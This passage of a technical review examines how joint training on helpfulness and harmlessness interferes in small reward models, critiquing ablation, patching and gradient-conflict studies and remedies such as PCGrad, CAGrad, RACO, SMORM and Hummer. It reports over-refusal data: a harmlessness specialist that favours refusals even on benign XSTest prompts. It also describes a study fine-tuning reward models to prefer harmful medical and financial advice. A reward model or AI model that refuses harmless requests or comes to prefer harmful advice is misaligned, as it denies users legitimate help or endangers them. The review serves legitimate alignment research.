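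The joint model's accuracy isn't broken down by objective, so its accuracy on each one could fall anywhere in a wide range. These estimates assume that the held-out comparisons have the same 73–27 split. If SmolLM2-135M lost no accuracy on helpfulness, its overall accuracy of 64.4% would imply about 48% on harmlessness, no better than guessing. If it lost no accuracy on harmlessness, its accuracy on helpfulness would be about 62%.

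### Specialists that refuse everything or nothing

Tanwar and Atanasova also ran the models on 25 tasks from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and sorted 17 under helpfulness and eight under harmlessness. The table shows results for some of the RewardBench tasks, averaged over the six encoders. Every item is a pair of responses. XSTest has one set of prompts that a model should refuse and another of prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In the adversarial LLMBar set, the wrong response answers a similar but different instruction.

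| Task | Better response | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | Refusal | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, should respond | Answer | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 |
| Do Not Answer | Refusal | 11.2 | 88.7 | 31.2 |
| AlpacaEval Easy | Stronger model's answer | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
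| AlpacaEval Hard | Stronger model's answer | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 |
| LLMBar Natural | Answer that follows the instruction | 61.4 | 44.4 | 57.2 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | Answer that follows the instruction | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |

Random guessing would get half the XSTest pairs right. The harmlessness specialist gets 5.8% of the "should respond" pairs right, so it clearly detects a difference between the two responses but ranks them in the wrong order. The simplest explanation is that it rewards refusals whatever the prompt. The helpfulness specialist does the reverse. Averaged over both halves of XSTest, the two specialists score 52% and 51%, so neither can distinguish dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous.

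The joint model averages 75%. On this test, the encoder learned something from training on both objectives that it didn't learn from either alone. A specialist can do well on its own training data by always rewarding compliance or always penalizing it. To fit both subsets, a model with one linear head needs a feature that combines compliance with the danger of the request, like the product in the earlier toy example. In SmolLM2, the average rises with size, from 68% at 135 million parameters to 78% at 360 million and 83% at 1.7 billion. For the three GPT-2 sizes, it is 72%, 75% and 74%.

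The joint model has learned harmlessness only in part. It recognises offensive requests but scores the compliant response above the refusal for most dangerous ones, and it does even worse on Do Not Answer. Bai and colleagues explain that crowdworkers' choices steered the conversations in the harmlessness data in a more harmful direction at each turn, whereas choices in the helpfulness conversations steered them in a better one. A joint model can therefore get some harmlessness comparisons right by recognising that a conversation has already turned harmful. A single plain question that should be refused lacks this clue, which may be why the model does poorly on such questions.

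Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint models frequently do worse than specialists. The difference is small on the 17 helpfulness tasks, where the joint model averages 50.4% and the helpfulness specialist 51.3%. The joint model is at most two points behind with any encoder, and with GPT-2 medium it is half a point ahead. On the harmlessness tasks, the joint model averages 60.6% and the harmlessness specialist 70.8%, but most of those tasks reward refusal, so a model that always refuses does well. A set with equal numbers of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer would favour the joint model.

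They also suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive responses, because the harmlessness specialist does better on LLMBar's adversarial sets. But I would expect the same scores from a model that just prefers the plainer response. The specialist also picks the weaker model's answer in 82% of the AlpacaEval Easy pairs, which is hard to reconcile with good judgement. *RMB* offers a similar explanation.

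*RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, observes that helpfulness favours detailed answers while harmlessness favours refusals, and suggests that reward models struggle to learn both styles. Large models can also favour detail. In the worst errors that Bai and colleagues found in a 52-billion-parameter model trained on both objectives, the model confidently chose a thorough, well-written but misleading response over one that admitted ignorance.

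### What behavioural retention measures

Tanwar and Atanasova define behavioural retention to measure what joint training loses. They take the items that at least one specialist gets right and compute the share that the joint model also gets right. The average is 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks, which they interpret as limited transfer from the specialists to the joint model.

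A retention of 1 is very hard to reach, because the joint model would have to be right whenever either specialist was. When the specialists always disagree, one of them is right on every item, so retention equals the joint model's accuracy. The real specialists come close to this on many tasks. On AlpacaEval Hard, retention is 0.958 and the joint model's accuracy is 94.2%. The figures are 0.426 and 41.6% on dangerous requests, and 0.872 and 87.0% on offensive ones.

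Low retention also doesn't necessarily mean that joint training destroyed anything. Retention on LLMBar Neighbor is 0.24 because the joint model resembles the helpfulness specialist. Even a perfect copy of that specialist would have a retention of only about 0.24 to 0.32 there, because the helpfulness specialist gets most of the pairs wrong and the harmlessness specialist gets most of them right.

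Chance differences between training runs also lower retention. If three models are each right on 70% of items and make independent errors, the third model's retention relative to the other two is 0.70, even if all three learned the same objective. Comparing three seeds of one specialist would give a proper baseline. Tanwar and Atanasova had the models to do this but did not report the comparison. Retention also adds little information beyond accuracy. In SmolLM2, retention on harmlessness tasks rises with model size from 0.53 to 0.65 to 0.73, close to the joint model's accuracy of 51%, 63% and 72%.

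### Neurons that serve both objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova next looked for the cause of the interference inside the encoder. For each specialist, they averaged the activation of every feed-forward neuron over data for that specialist's objective and selected the 10% of neurons with the highest averages. They then set these neurons' activations to zero. The harmlessness specialist lost about 12 points on harmlessness tasks, and the helpfulness specialist lost 7 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off random neurons lowered performance less.

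Each specialist also improved on the other objective's tasks, the helpfulness specialist by about 5 points. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the selected neurons hold back the opposing objective, but damage of any kind could have this effect. A damaged reward model moves towards random guessing, which lowers scores above 50% and raises scores below it. RewardBench has 17 subsets, which gives 34 average accuracies for the two specialists. Of these, 33 moved closer to 50%, and the other went from 49.4% to 50.9%. The helpfulness specialist's accuracy on dangerous requests, for example, rose from 0.2% to 14.1%, so it still preferred compliance about 86% of the time.

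Choosing neurons for their high average activation makes such damage likely. A neuron that is strongly active on every response can't help rank two of them, but it is still likely to be chosen, and setting it to zero changes the input to everything after it. Replacing each activation with its average would avoid this, but Tanwar and Atanasova tried that and rejected it because the results were too unstable, with accuracies from 7% to 79% across models.

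The two specialists' sets of neurons overlap by about 50%, measured as the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlap by about 30%. This baseline is high because the selected neurons cluster in the late layers. (The figures don't quite fit together. Two sets of 10% with an overlap of 50% would share 6.7% of all neurons, but Tanwar and Atanasova put the shared neurons at under 5%.)

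The specialists' overlap may exceed chance because both started from the same pretrained encoder, not because of preference training. A neuron that was very active on conversations before fine-tuning would probably stay very active in both. The joint model overlaps with the helpfulness specialist by 60% and with the harmlessness specialist by 50%, so even models that share much of their training data differ considerably. The overlap between two seeds of the same specialist would again be a better baseline than the overlap between random sets of neurons.

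Switching off different groups of neurons in the joint model gave more informative results. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points.

| Neurons switched off | All harmlessness tasks | All helpfulness tasks | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both specialists | −10.0 | −4.4 | −25.5 | −5.8 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 | −5.0 | +6.2 |
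| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

Removing the harmlessness-only neurons makes the joint model refuse less. Its accuracy on "should respond" prompts moves further above 50%, so drift towards guessing can't explain the change, and these neurons seem to push the model towards refusal. Removing the shared neurons makes the joint model worse at both halves of XSTest, which suggests that the two objectives both need these neurons rather than compete over them. The shared group is also probably the largest of the three, which would account for part of the effect of removing it.

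The best evidence for conflict comes from activation patching. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the joint model and checked whether the two changes moved accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). The score averaged −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it averaged −0.04, compared with 0.09 for random neurons, which is almost no difference.

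The same neurons can push the joint model towards refusal or compliance, depending on which specialist supplied their activations. This finding is real, but some neurons must encode the difference between the specialists, which had already learned opposite responses to harmful requests. The finding doesn't show that these neurons caused the joint model's loss of accuracy, because joint training can give them a third activity pattern that depends on the prompt. Shared neurons also don't establish gradient conflict, just as shared parameters don't. Conflict seems likely early in joint training, before the encoder can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but patching finished models can't confirm it.

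### Smaller score gaps and angles

Even where the joint model ranks a pair correctly, its scores lie closer to zero than the specialists' scores. A less accurate model should have smaller gaps between the scores of the two responses, so this is weak evidence for the weaker calibration that Tanwar and Atanasova describe. If a model gives every pair the same gap, the calibrated gap is log(0.70/0.30), or 0.85, when the model is right 70% of the time, and 0.58 when it is right 64% of the time. A joint model with gaps as large as its specialist's would be overconfident. Bai and colleagues compared the gaps with actual accuracy, so the slight under-confidence they found in their mixed models is better evidence of a calibration problem.

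Gaps can also shrink when no second objective is involved. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family on 1,000 comparisons of medical or financial advice that labelled the harmful response as better. As a control, they used 1,000 medical comparisons in which both responses were sound and the label favoured the politer one. For 799 test pairs of sound and harmful advice, they then measured the angle between the two responses' last-token vectors, which the model's head uses to compute the reward.

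| Llama-based reward model | Angle at the last token | Angle after mean pooling | Prefers the harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 27.6° | 28.9° | 0% |
| Trained on politeness | 4.0° | 23.9° | 9.5% |
| Trained on harmful medical advice | 3.6° | 22.3° | 87.6% |
| Trained on harmful financial advice | 4.0° | 22.5° | 97.6% |

The benign control shrank the angle between good and bad responses about as much as the harmful training did. In the Qwen-based model it shrank it more, from 31.3° to 8.0°, compared with about 11.8° for harmful training. Full fine-tuning of the Llama-based model gave the same pattern, so the adapters didn't cause it. A small angle therefore doesn't show that the training data contained conflicting objectives.

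The angle matters because it determines the score gap. The score is the product of the length of **h**, the length of the head's weight vector and the cosine of the angle α between them. Neither length changed much in the Llama-based model, and the head's direction hardly moved, which leaves

$$r_{\text{sound}}-r_{\text{harmful}}\approx 0.99\times145\times(\cos\alpha_{\text{sound}}-\cos\alpha_{\text{harmful}})$$

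Before fine-tuning, the cosines were 0.209 and −0.049, with a gap of 37. After politeness training, they were 0.001 and −0.020, with a gap of 3. Harmful training then went slightly further and put the harmful response ahead, but only by about 1° past equality. After 10 of 63 training steps, 60–70% of the shrinking was already complete, while the models still preferred the sound response in more than 90% of pairs.

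Puri and Prakash attribute the shrinking to narrow fine-tuning, but the Bradley–Terry loss suggests a more specific cause. If a model scores the response labelled worse 37 points higher than the other, its loss on that pair is about 37. Cutting the gap to 3 reduces the loss to about 3. When a model's score gaps are large, shrinking all of them quickly reduces its loss on the pairs it ranks opposite to their labels. This explanation also applies to the control, because the original Llama-based model preferred the politer response in only 40% of such pairs, so its rankings contradicted 60% of the labels. Fine-tuning on pairs that the model already ranks correctly would distinguish the two explanations, because the angle should hardly shrink if contradicted labels are the cause.

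The mean-pooled angles show that much of the difference between sound and harmful advice survived at other tokens. Benchmark accuracy also barely changed, with the two harmful Llama-based models losing about 5 points on RewardBench 2 while their score gaps collapsed. Both reward models come from one developer, and Puri and Prakash ran nearly every configuration only once, so it is uncertain whether a small encoder would behave the same way. Researchers comparing a joint model's vectors with a specialist's should still include a benign control before attributing a smaller angle to interference.

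### How far the two objectives agree

*RMB* reports that, among reward models with strong overall results, those that do well on helpfulness tend to rank lower on harmlessness. This comparison of finished models seems to support a trade-off, but part of the pattern could come from looking only at strong models. Even if the two abilities were unrelated across all reward models, they would appear opposed within the top group, because a model that is weak on one can have a high average only if it is strong on the other.

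*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* reports a moderate positive cosine between the weight changes for helpfulness and harmlessness, which suggests that the two objectives partly agree. To isolate each preference, Liang, Hsu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train two copies of a language model with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one on the normal labels and the other with those labels reversed. They then subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's. Adding both resulting vectors to the 3-billion-parameter model improved its helpfulness and harmlessness.

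The random seed doesn't explain the positive cosine, because vectors for the same objective from different seeds have a cosine of 0.999. When Liang and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, the same comparison gave only 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmlessness, so a low cosine between two objectives would have meant little with that method.

Their results also show that a full training run can partly hide the conflict between opposing labels. In direct preference optimisation, the model starts out predicting 50% for every pair, so reversing the labels exactly reverses the first gradient, giving a cosine of −1. By the end of training, the weight changes from normal and reversed labels had cosines between −0.47 and −0.71. The changes were partly similar, perhaps because both copies of the model adapted to the same kind of text. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's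 removes the changes they share, so the final vectors measure preference more cleanly than either copy alone.

### The missing gradient measurement

Tanwar and Atanasova did not record gradients. A limited literature search found no measurement of the cosine similarity between the gradients of different preference objectives in a reward model of any size, though one may exist. The closest measurements come from other kinds of models.

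*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares the gradient for a user's fine-tuning task with the gradient for keeping a language model safe. The cosine between them was 0.02 when the user's data contained no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were. The two losses were the same throughout, so the conflict depended on the data. Even when every example was harmful, the gradients were much closer to perpendicular than to opposite, possibly because of noise between batches.

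*Reward Lightning* (2026) trained a video generator with one loss for realism and another for human preference, and averaged the cosine between their gradients over 1,000 training steps. The cosine was −0.14 with a reward model that worked on pixels, −0.06 with one that had a separate encoder, and 0.41 when both losses went through a shared encoder. The gradients agreed more when the losses shared an encoder, whereas the shared neurons in small reward models might suggest the opposite. But these are the generator's gradients, and they may align partly because both losses pass through the same features.

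The missing measurement, the cosine between the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients, would take little compute at this scale. SmolLM2 would be the natural place to start, because joint training hurts performance much less in its larger models than in its smaller ones. If gradient conflict causes the drop in performance, the cosines, corrected for batch noise, should be clearly more negative at 135 million parameters than at 1.7 billion, at the same stage of training. Similar cosines at both sizes would point to some other cause.

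## What reduces interference and what it costs

Joint training on helpfulness and harmlessness lowered SmolLM2-135M's accuracy by about 6 points. The remedy depends on the cause, which could be the single score, the mix of data or the size of the encoder. Separate heads help if one score has to fit opposite labels. Changing the gradients or the data helps if one objective's training signal overwhelms the other's. A larger encoder, or a separate model for each objective, helps if the encoder can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

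### Separate scores on one encoder

Each preference dimension can have its own head. An extra head adds only 576 weights to SmolLM2-135M and needs no extra pass through the encoder, but gradients from different dimensions can still conflict in the encoder.

Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025), in *MOSLIM*, replaced separate reward models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with a single model that has a head for each, which sorts responses into grades. With two grades per dimension, a 7-billion-parameter model picked the right grade 66% of the time and a 72-billion-parameter model 72%. With five grades for helpfulness and honesty, the figures were 29% and 38%. They compared their reward models with GPT-4 but not with three separate reward models, so the results don't show whether sharing an encoder lowers accuracy. They also didn't test any small reward models.

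Ratings can also improve a reward model that ranks responses by a single score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put a Bradley–Terry head and a multi-rating head on the same encoder and trained them together. Their method, SMORM, adds the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons to the squared error on ratings:

$$-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\!\left(\mathbf{w}_S^\top(\mathbf{h}^{\text{chosen}}-\mathbf{h}^{\text{rejected}})\right)+\mathbb{E}\left\|\mathbf{W}_M^\top\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{r}\right\|^2$$

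Here **w**_S is the Bradley–Terry head, **W**_M has one column per rating, and **r** lists the actual ratings. The comparisons and ratings can come from different prompts. After training, a developer can rank responses by the Bradley–Terry score, the mean of the predicted ratings, or an average of the two. Each option takes one encoder pass per response.

The table shows the average RewardBench accuracy, in percent, of small reward models built on Gemma-2B-it.

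| Comparisons | Ratings | Score used for ranking | One head trained alone | Both heads trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | UltraFeedback | Bradley–Terry | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| 400,000 | UltraFeedback | Mean rating | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | Bradley–Terry | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | Mean rating | 55.8 | 65.4 |

The Bradley–Terry score improved in all four RewardBench categories with both datasets. The largest gain was on safety, from 66.2% to 81.1% with HelpSteer2. So there is no sign of negative transfer from the ratings to the single score, even in a small encoder. The mean rating also improved with Mistral-7B, from 66.0% to 79.9% with HelpSteer2.

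Combining two kinds of loss doesn't account for all of these gains. The jointly trained models learned from both data sets, while each model in the "alone" column learned from only one. GRM, another method tested alongside SMORM, uses no ratings and instead trains the reward model to generate text as well. Its best version reached 71.5% with 400,000 preference comparisons and 69.5% with 40,000, achieving most of SMORM's improvement. Any second task that keeps the encoder from overfitting the comparisons may therefore provide part of the benefit.

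In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues partly controlled for the extra data by keeping only the HelpSteer2 ratings of responses that already appeared in the comparisons, so the ratings added labels but no new text. They then used the Gemma-2B reward models for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, on prompts from a different source than the training data, and scored the resulting responses with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. SMORM's responses scored higher than those from any of the other methods. In best-of-n sampling, averaging the scores of separately trained comparison and rating models did worse than using the comparison model alone. SMORM's Bradley–Terry score did about as well by itself as when averaged with the rating head's output, so a developer can discard that head after training.

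### Why the two losses might help each other

Zhang and colleagues first argue that a high Bradley–Terry score guarantees a reasonable mean rating. Writing *r*_S for the score and *r*_M for the mean rating, they prove that

$$r_M\ge c\,r_S-\varepsilon$$

for some constants *c* and ε. They assume that the ratings, taken together, tend to be higher in the direction that separates chosen responses from rejected ones. This is plausible for HelpSteer2, because people usually choose the response with better ratings. It is less plausible for helpfulness and harmlessness on prompts where the more helpful response is also the more harmful.

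The inequality isn't very informative unless ε is small. The theorem assumes that the encoder's vectors have limited length, so both scores stay within fixed ranges. If both lie between −5 and 5 and *c* is 1, an ε of 10 satisfies the inequality even for two unrelated scores, and the theorem doesn't show that ε is smaller than that.

They also argue that joint training makes both heads more accurate because each loss provides information about the same encoder weights. Suppose we estimate a number by averaging 100 measurements, each with an error variance of 1. The expected squared error of the average is 0.01. With 100 more measurements of the same number, it falls to 0.005. But if the extra measurements are of a number 0.2 larger, the combined average is too high by 0.1 on average, and its expected squared error rises to 0.015.

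The proof assumes that the same encoder weights are ideal for both heads. If the two objectives need different weights, joint training can pull the encoder away from both ideals, which would be negative transfer. The theorem explains why joint training helps when the objectives are compatible, but it doesn't establish that they are. The evidence that they are compatible is the improvement on RewardBench.

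### Choosing weights by entropy

ArmoRM and similar models need weights to combine their separate ratings. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) base the weights on how widely each rating varies. They used Llama3-70B-Instruct to rate the responses in 70,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. They then calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common.

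Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response that people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93. ENCORE therefore gives rule *k* the weight

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

where *H*ₖ is its entropy and τ, usually 2, sets how strongly entropy counts. Suppose one rule splits responses evenly between two ratings and another spreads them evenly over five. Their entropies are 0.69 and 1.61, so their weights are about 0.61 and 0.39.

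On RewardBench's safety tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% with these weights, 85.5% with equal weights and 86.0% with a learned gating network. Nearly all of the gain over equal weights came from one task, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. The other four tasks changed by 2 points or less. Li and colleagues tested only 8-billion-parameter reward models.

Entropy is, in principle, an unreliable guide to how much weight a rule should get. A rule that gives every response the same rating would get the largest weight, although it can't rank anything, while a rule whose evenly spread ratings agreed perfectly with people's preferences would get the smallest. Li and colleagues offer a supporting theorem, but it describes a high-entropy rule as one that doesn't rate better responses higher, so it shows that uninformative rules deserve little weight but not that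 high entropy makes a rule uninformative.

ENCORE adds almost no compute because it uses the ratings the model was already trained on. But it only changes how the scores are combined after training, so it can't undo interference between objectives in the encoder.

### Changing conflicting gradients

Some methods keep the losses as they are and change how their gradients combine. Yu, Kumar and colleagues introduced one of the best known, PCGrad, in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). At each step, PCGrad computes the gradient of each loss on the shared weights separately. If two gradients have a negative inner product, it removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

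$$\mathbf{g}_1'=\mathbf{g}_1-\frac{\mathbf{g}_1\cdot\mathbf{g}_2}{\|\mathbf{g}_2\|^2}\,\mathbf{g}_2$$

It corrects **g**₂ in the same way, using the original **g**₁, and then adds the two corrected gradients. With more than two objectives, it corrects each gradient against the others one at a time, in random order.

The gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1) from the earlier example have inner product −2, so PCGrad changes the first to (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4) and the second to (−2, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). A descent step with learning rate 0.01 along their sum, (0.2, 1.4), lowers the first loss by 0.002 and the second by 0.01, whereas the same step with the original gradients raised the first by 0.01 and lowered the second by 0.03. For two conflicting gradients at an angle φ, a small PCGrad step lowers each loss by 1 − cos²φ times as much as a step on that loss alone would, so both losses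 fall unless the gradients are exactly opposite.

The vector (0.2, 1.4) also equals 3 times the first gradient plus 1.4 times the second. With two objectives, PCGrad is therefore the same as choosing new loss weights at every step. Here the second loss has 0.47 times the weight of the first, within the 0.4 to 0.5 range in which both losses fall.

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), from 2021, starts with the average gradient **g**₀. It considers every update whose distance from **g**₀ is at most *c* times the length of **g**₀, where *c* is between 0 and 1. Among these, it picks the update that does the most for whichever loss improves least. In practice, CAGrad first finds the right mixture of the gradients, **g**ₚ, and then adds a vector of length *c*‖**g**₀‖ in that direction:

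$$\mathbf{g}_0+c\,\|\mathbf{g}_0\|\,\frac{\mathbf{g}_p}{\|\mathbf{g}_p\|}$$

For the gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1), the average is (−0.5, 0.5), and the mixture is just the first gradient. The table shows the change in each loss after a step of size 0.01.

| *c* | Update | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | (−0.50, 0.50) | +0.0050 | −0.0150 |
| 0.4 | (−0.22, 0.50) | +0.0022 | −0.0093 |
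| 0.8 | (0.07, 0.50) | −0.0007 | −0.0037 |

A small *c* reduces the harm to the first loss but doesn't remove it. Here both losses fall only when *c* is above about 0.71, and the second then falls much more slowly.

Both methods need extra memory and compute during training but not at inference. They store a separate gradient for each objective, and at four bytes per weight, each gradient takes 0.54 gigabytes for SmolLM2-135M and 6.8 gigabytes for SmolLM2-1.7B. They also react to batch noise as if it were a real conflict.

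### Clipped CAGrad in language models

RACO (Chen et al., 2026) adapts CAGrad to preference data. It trains language models directly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), so its results are about policies rather than reward models. But DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to an implicit reward, so opposite labels produce opposite gradients for the same reason as in reward models.

RACO replaces the average gradient in CAGrad with a sum weighted by the user's preferences. Chen and colleagues found that, with this change, CAGrad often corrected too far towards the objective with the smaller weight. RACO therefore caps each objective's weight in **g**ₚ at its user weight. Suppose the user weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad's weights are 0.4 and 0.6. RACO cuts the second weight from 0.6 to 0.2, so the preferred objective makes up two thirds of the total weight instead of two fifths.

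This limit has no effect in the most one-sided case. If CAGrad's mixture is 0 and 1, RACO cuts it to 0 and 0.2, but then rescales the correction to its original length. The correction still points entirely towards the less-preferred objective. Chen and colleagues' theorem that clipping speeds up training therefore applies only when both shares are above zero.

RACO was tested by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, first for quality and conciseness and then for quality and faithfulness. When quality had a weight of 0.8 or 0.2, training on a fixed weighted sum of the objectives generally improved the more heavily weighted one at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. The tests for helpfulness and harmlessness used four 4-billion-parameter models, two from the Qwen family and two from the Gemma family, and GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses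 with those of two other methods.

With equal weights, RACO won between 47% and 71% of these comparisons, and less than half in three of eight cases. The published win rates are all close to multiples of 1/166, which suggests 83 or 166 judgements per comparison. With so few judgements, a win rate within about 8 points of 50% could be due to chance, and four of the eight are that close. RACO did better when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, winning between 53% and 77%.

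### Opposite labels on one score

When helpfulness favours response *a* and harmlessness favours response *b*, the two labels give exactly opposite gradients on a shared score. No optimiser can satisfy both labels, because the score can only put *a* first, put *b* first or tie them. PCGrad cancels both gradients and leaves the scores unchanged. CAGrad moves the scores towards a compromise, but more slowly than the average gradient would. A fixed weighted loss converges to a prediction that matches the weights, so with 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the model predicts an 80% chance that people prefer *a*.

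In 60% of the summary pairs used for RACO, the better summary was also the longer one, so quality and conciseness had opposite labels. Chen and colleagues measured success on each objective by σ(*x*), where *x* is how much higher the model's log-probability is for the preferred summary than for the other. When the labels are opposite, the two measures are σ(*x*) and σ(−*x*), which add up to 1, so training can raise one only by lowering the other. RACO's improvement on both objectives must therefore come from the 40% of pairs whose labels agree.

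When a pair of responses has opposite labels on two dimensions, a reward model with one score can be right about at most one of them. If the dimensions disagree on a share *q* of the pairs, the model's accuracy averaged over both can't exceed 1 − *q*/2, or 70% when *q* is 60%. Giving each dimension its own head removes this limit.

### Fixed weights

Two papers from 2022 challenged the need for methods such as PCGrad. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al.) found that adding up the losses matched or beat specialised optimisers if the models also had standard regularisation, such as weight decay. It suggests that many of these optimisers work mainly as regularisers. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani et al.) found that, on language and vision tasks, the specialised methods did no better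 than a weighted sum of the losses with well-chosen weights. Neither paper tested reward models.

These findings are less surprising given the mathematics of PCGrad. If PCGrad amounts to choosing weights at every step, good fixed weights may provide most of the benefit without responding to noise in each batch.

More recent results are mixed. The multilingual models in *PiKE* gained little from removing conflicts, but conflicts were rare in that setting. Chen and colleagues report a clear advantage for RACO over fixed weights on data with many conflicts. They compared the methods at five weightings, which is fairer than using only one. But they chose RACO's *c* separately for each model family, from 0.4 to 0.8, and fixed weighting has no equivalent setting. A stricter comparison would give both methods the same number of training runs for tuning their settings, including the learning rate.

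Chen and colleagues also prove that if RACO converges, it converges to a point where the gradient of the fixed weighted loss is zero. Ordinary training on that loss is meant to reach the same kind of point. RACO's advantage must therefore come from reaching a better one or from making better progress before training stops.

Fixed weights are the natural first test for a small reward model because they need no extra gradients. On HH-RLHF, where about 73% of comparisons concern helpfulness, increasing the weight on harmlessness might recover some of the lost accuracy, but Tanwar and Atanasova did not report testing this.

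### Changing the data

In *Hummer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce conflict by building a different data set. To measure conflict, they trained a reward model on all of a data set's dimensions. They then made a copy for each dimension, trained it further on that dimension alone and recorded how far its accuracy on the others fell. Their metric, Alignment Dimension Conflict, is the average of the squared falls, with any improvement counted as zero. For example, if further training on helpfulness lowers accuracy on harmlessness by 10 points and further training on harmlessness lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 8, the metric is (100 + 64)/2 = 82.

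Hummer consists of comparisons from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 rated the responses on six dimensions (accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity), and Wu and colleagues assigned each pair to the dimension with the largest rating gap. They trained Llama 2-7B reward models on three data sets. The table's last column is the square root of the metric, which gives a typical fall if the metric is in squared percentage points.

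| Data set | Sampling | Conflict metric | RewardBench (%) | Typical fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Ordinary | 85.0 | 56.7 | 9.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Ordinary | 67.2 | 68.3 | 8.2 |
| Hummer | Ordinary | 14.4 | 68.6 | 3.8 |
| Hummer | Adaptive | 11.0 | 71.5 | 3.3 |

Most of the reduction in conflict comes from the data. But Hummer has no harmlessness dimension, so it avoids the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness rather than resolving it. Its pairs are also easier to learn because each is labeled only for the dimension on which the two responses differ most. If one response is much more accurate but slightly less concise, the pair is labeled only for accuracy.

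The metric also measures forgetting, which is different from negative transfer. A model might learn two dimensions perfectly in joint training and still lose one of them after further training on the other alone. How much it forgets depends on the learning rate, the length of the extra training, and the data.

Adaptive sampling is easier to apply to existing data. It starts by drawing equally from every dimension. After every 128 steps, it measures accuracy on each dimension and changes the share *λ*ᵢ of the training data by

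$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\lambda_i+\eta(\bar u-u_i)$$

where *u*ᵢ is the accuracy on dimension *i*, ū is the average accuracy and η controls the speed of adjustment. It then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. With accuracies of 75% and 65% and an η of 1, for example, equal shares become 45% and 55%.

On Hummer, adaptive sampling raised the RewardBench score by 3 points. The only extra computation is the regular accuracy measurement, so training a small reward model this way should add little computation, but Wu and colleagues tested only the 7-billion-parameter model. Drawing more data from a dimension has the same average effect on the gradient as giving its loss more weight, so adaptive sampling can't satisfy opposite labels either. It may also waste training on a dimension whose accuracy is low because its labels are noisy.

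Another approach is to discard comparisons. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues used their small reward models to select the comparisons with the least label conflict, then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on them with DPO. The table shows the language model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, and the computing time for selection and training.

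| UltraFeedback data used | Win rate | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 21.1 | 33.6 |
| Random 30% | 19.6 | 10.1 |
| 30% selected with small reward models | 26.1 | 18.6 |
| 30% selected with the original ratings | 25.4 | 10.1 |

Training on the selected data took less computing time than training on all the data and worked better. Selecting data by the original ratings worked almost as well as selecting it with small reward models and took no extra computing time, so the reward models are mainly useful for data that lack ratings. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of conflicting labels from 10% to 30%, the win rate fell from 21.1% to 16.4% with all the data, but only from 26.1% to 24.7% with the selected data.

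In these experiments, small reward models with 1 or 3 billion parameters filtered the data, and the 3-billion-parameter models worked slightly better. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the filtered data would improve a small reward model itself. The filter could also discard data that reflects real trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Adding capacity

A developer can also give the objectives more capacity, shared or separate. The table compares five designs for *k* preference dimensions, with numbers for *k* = 5 and SmolLM2 encoders. *P* is the number of parameters in the encoder, *d* is the width of its vector and *a* is the size of an adapter. The memory figures are for 16-bit weights, and the compute for a pass is assumed to be proportional to the number of parameters.

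| Design | Parameters | Memory for *k* = 5 | Passes per response | Relative compute for *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
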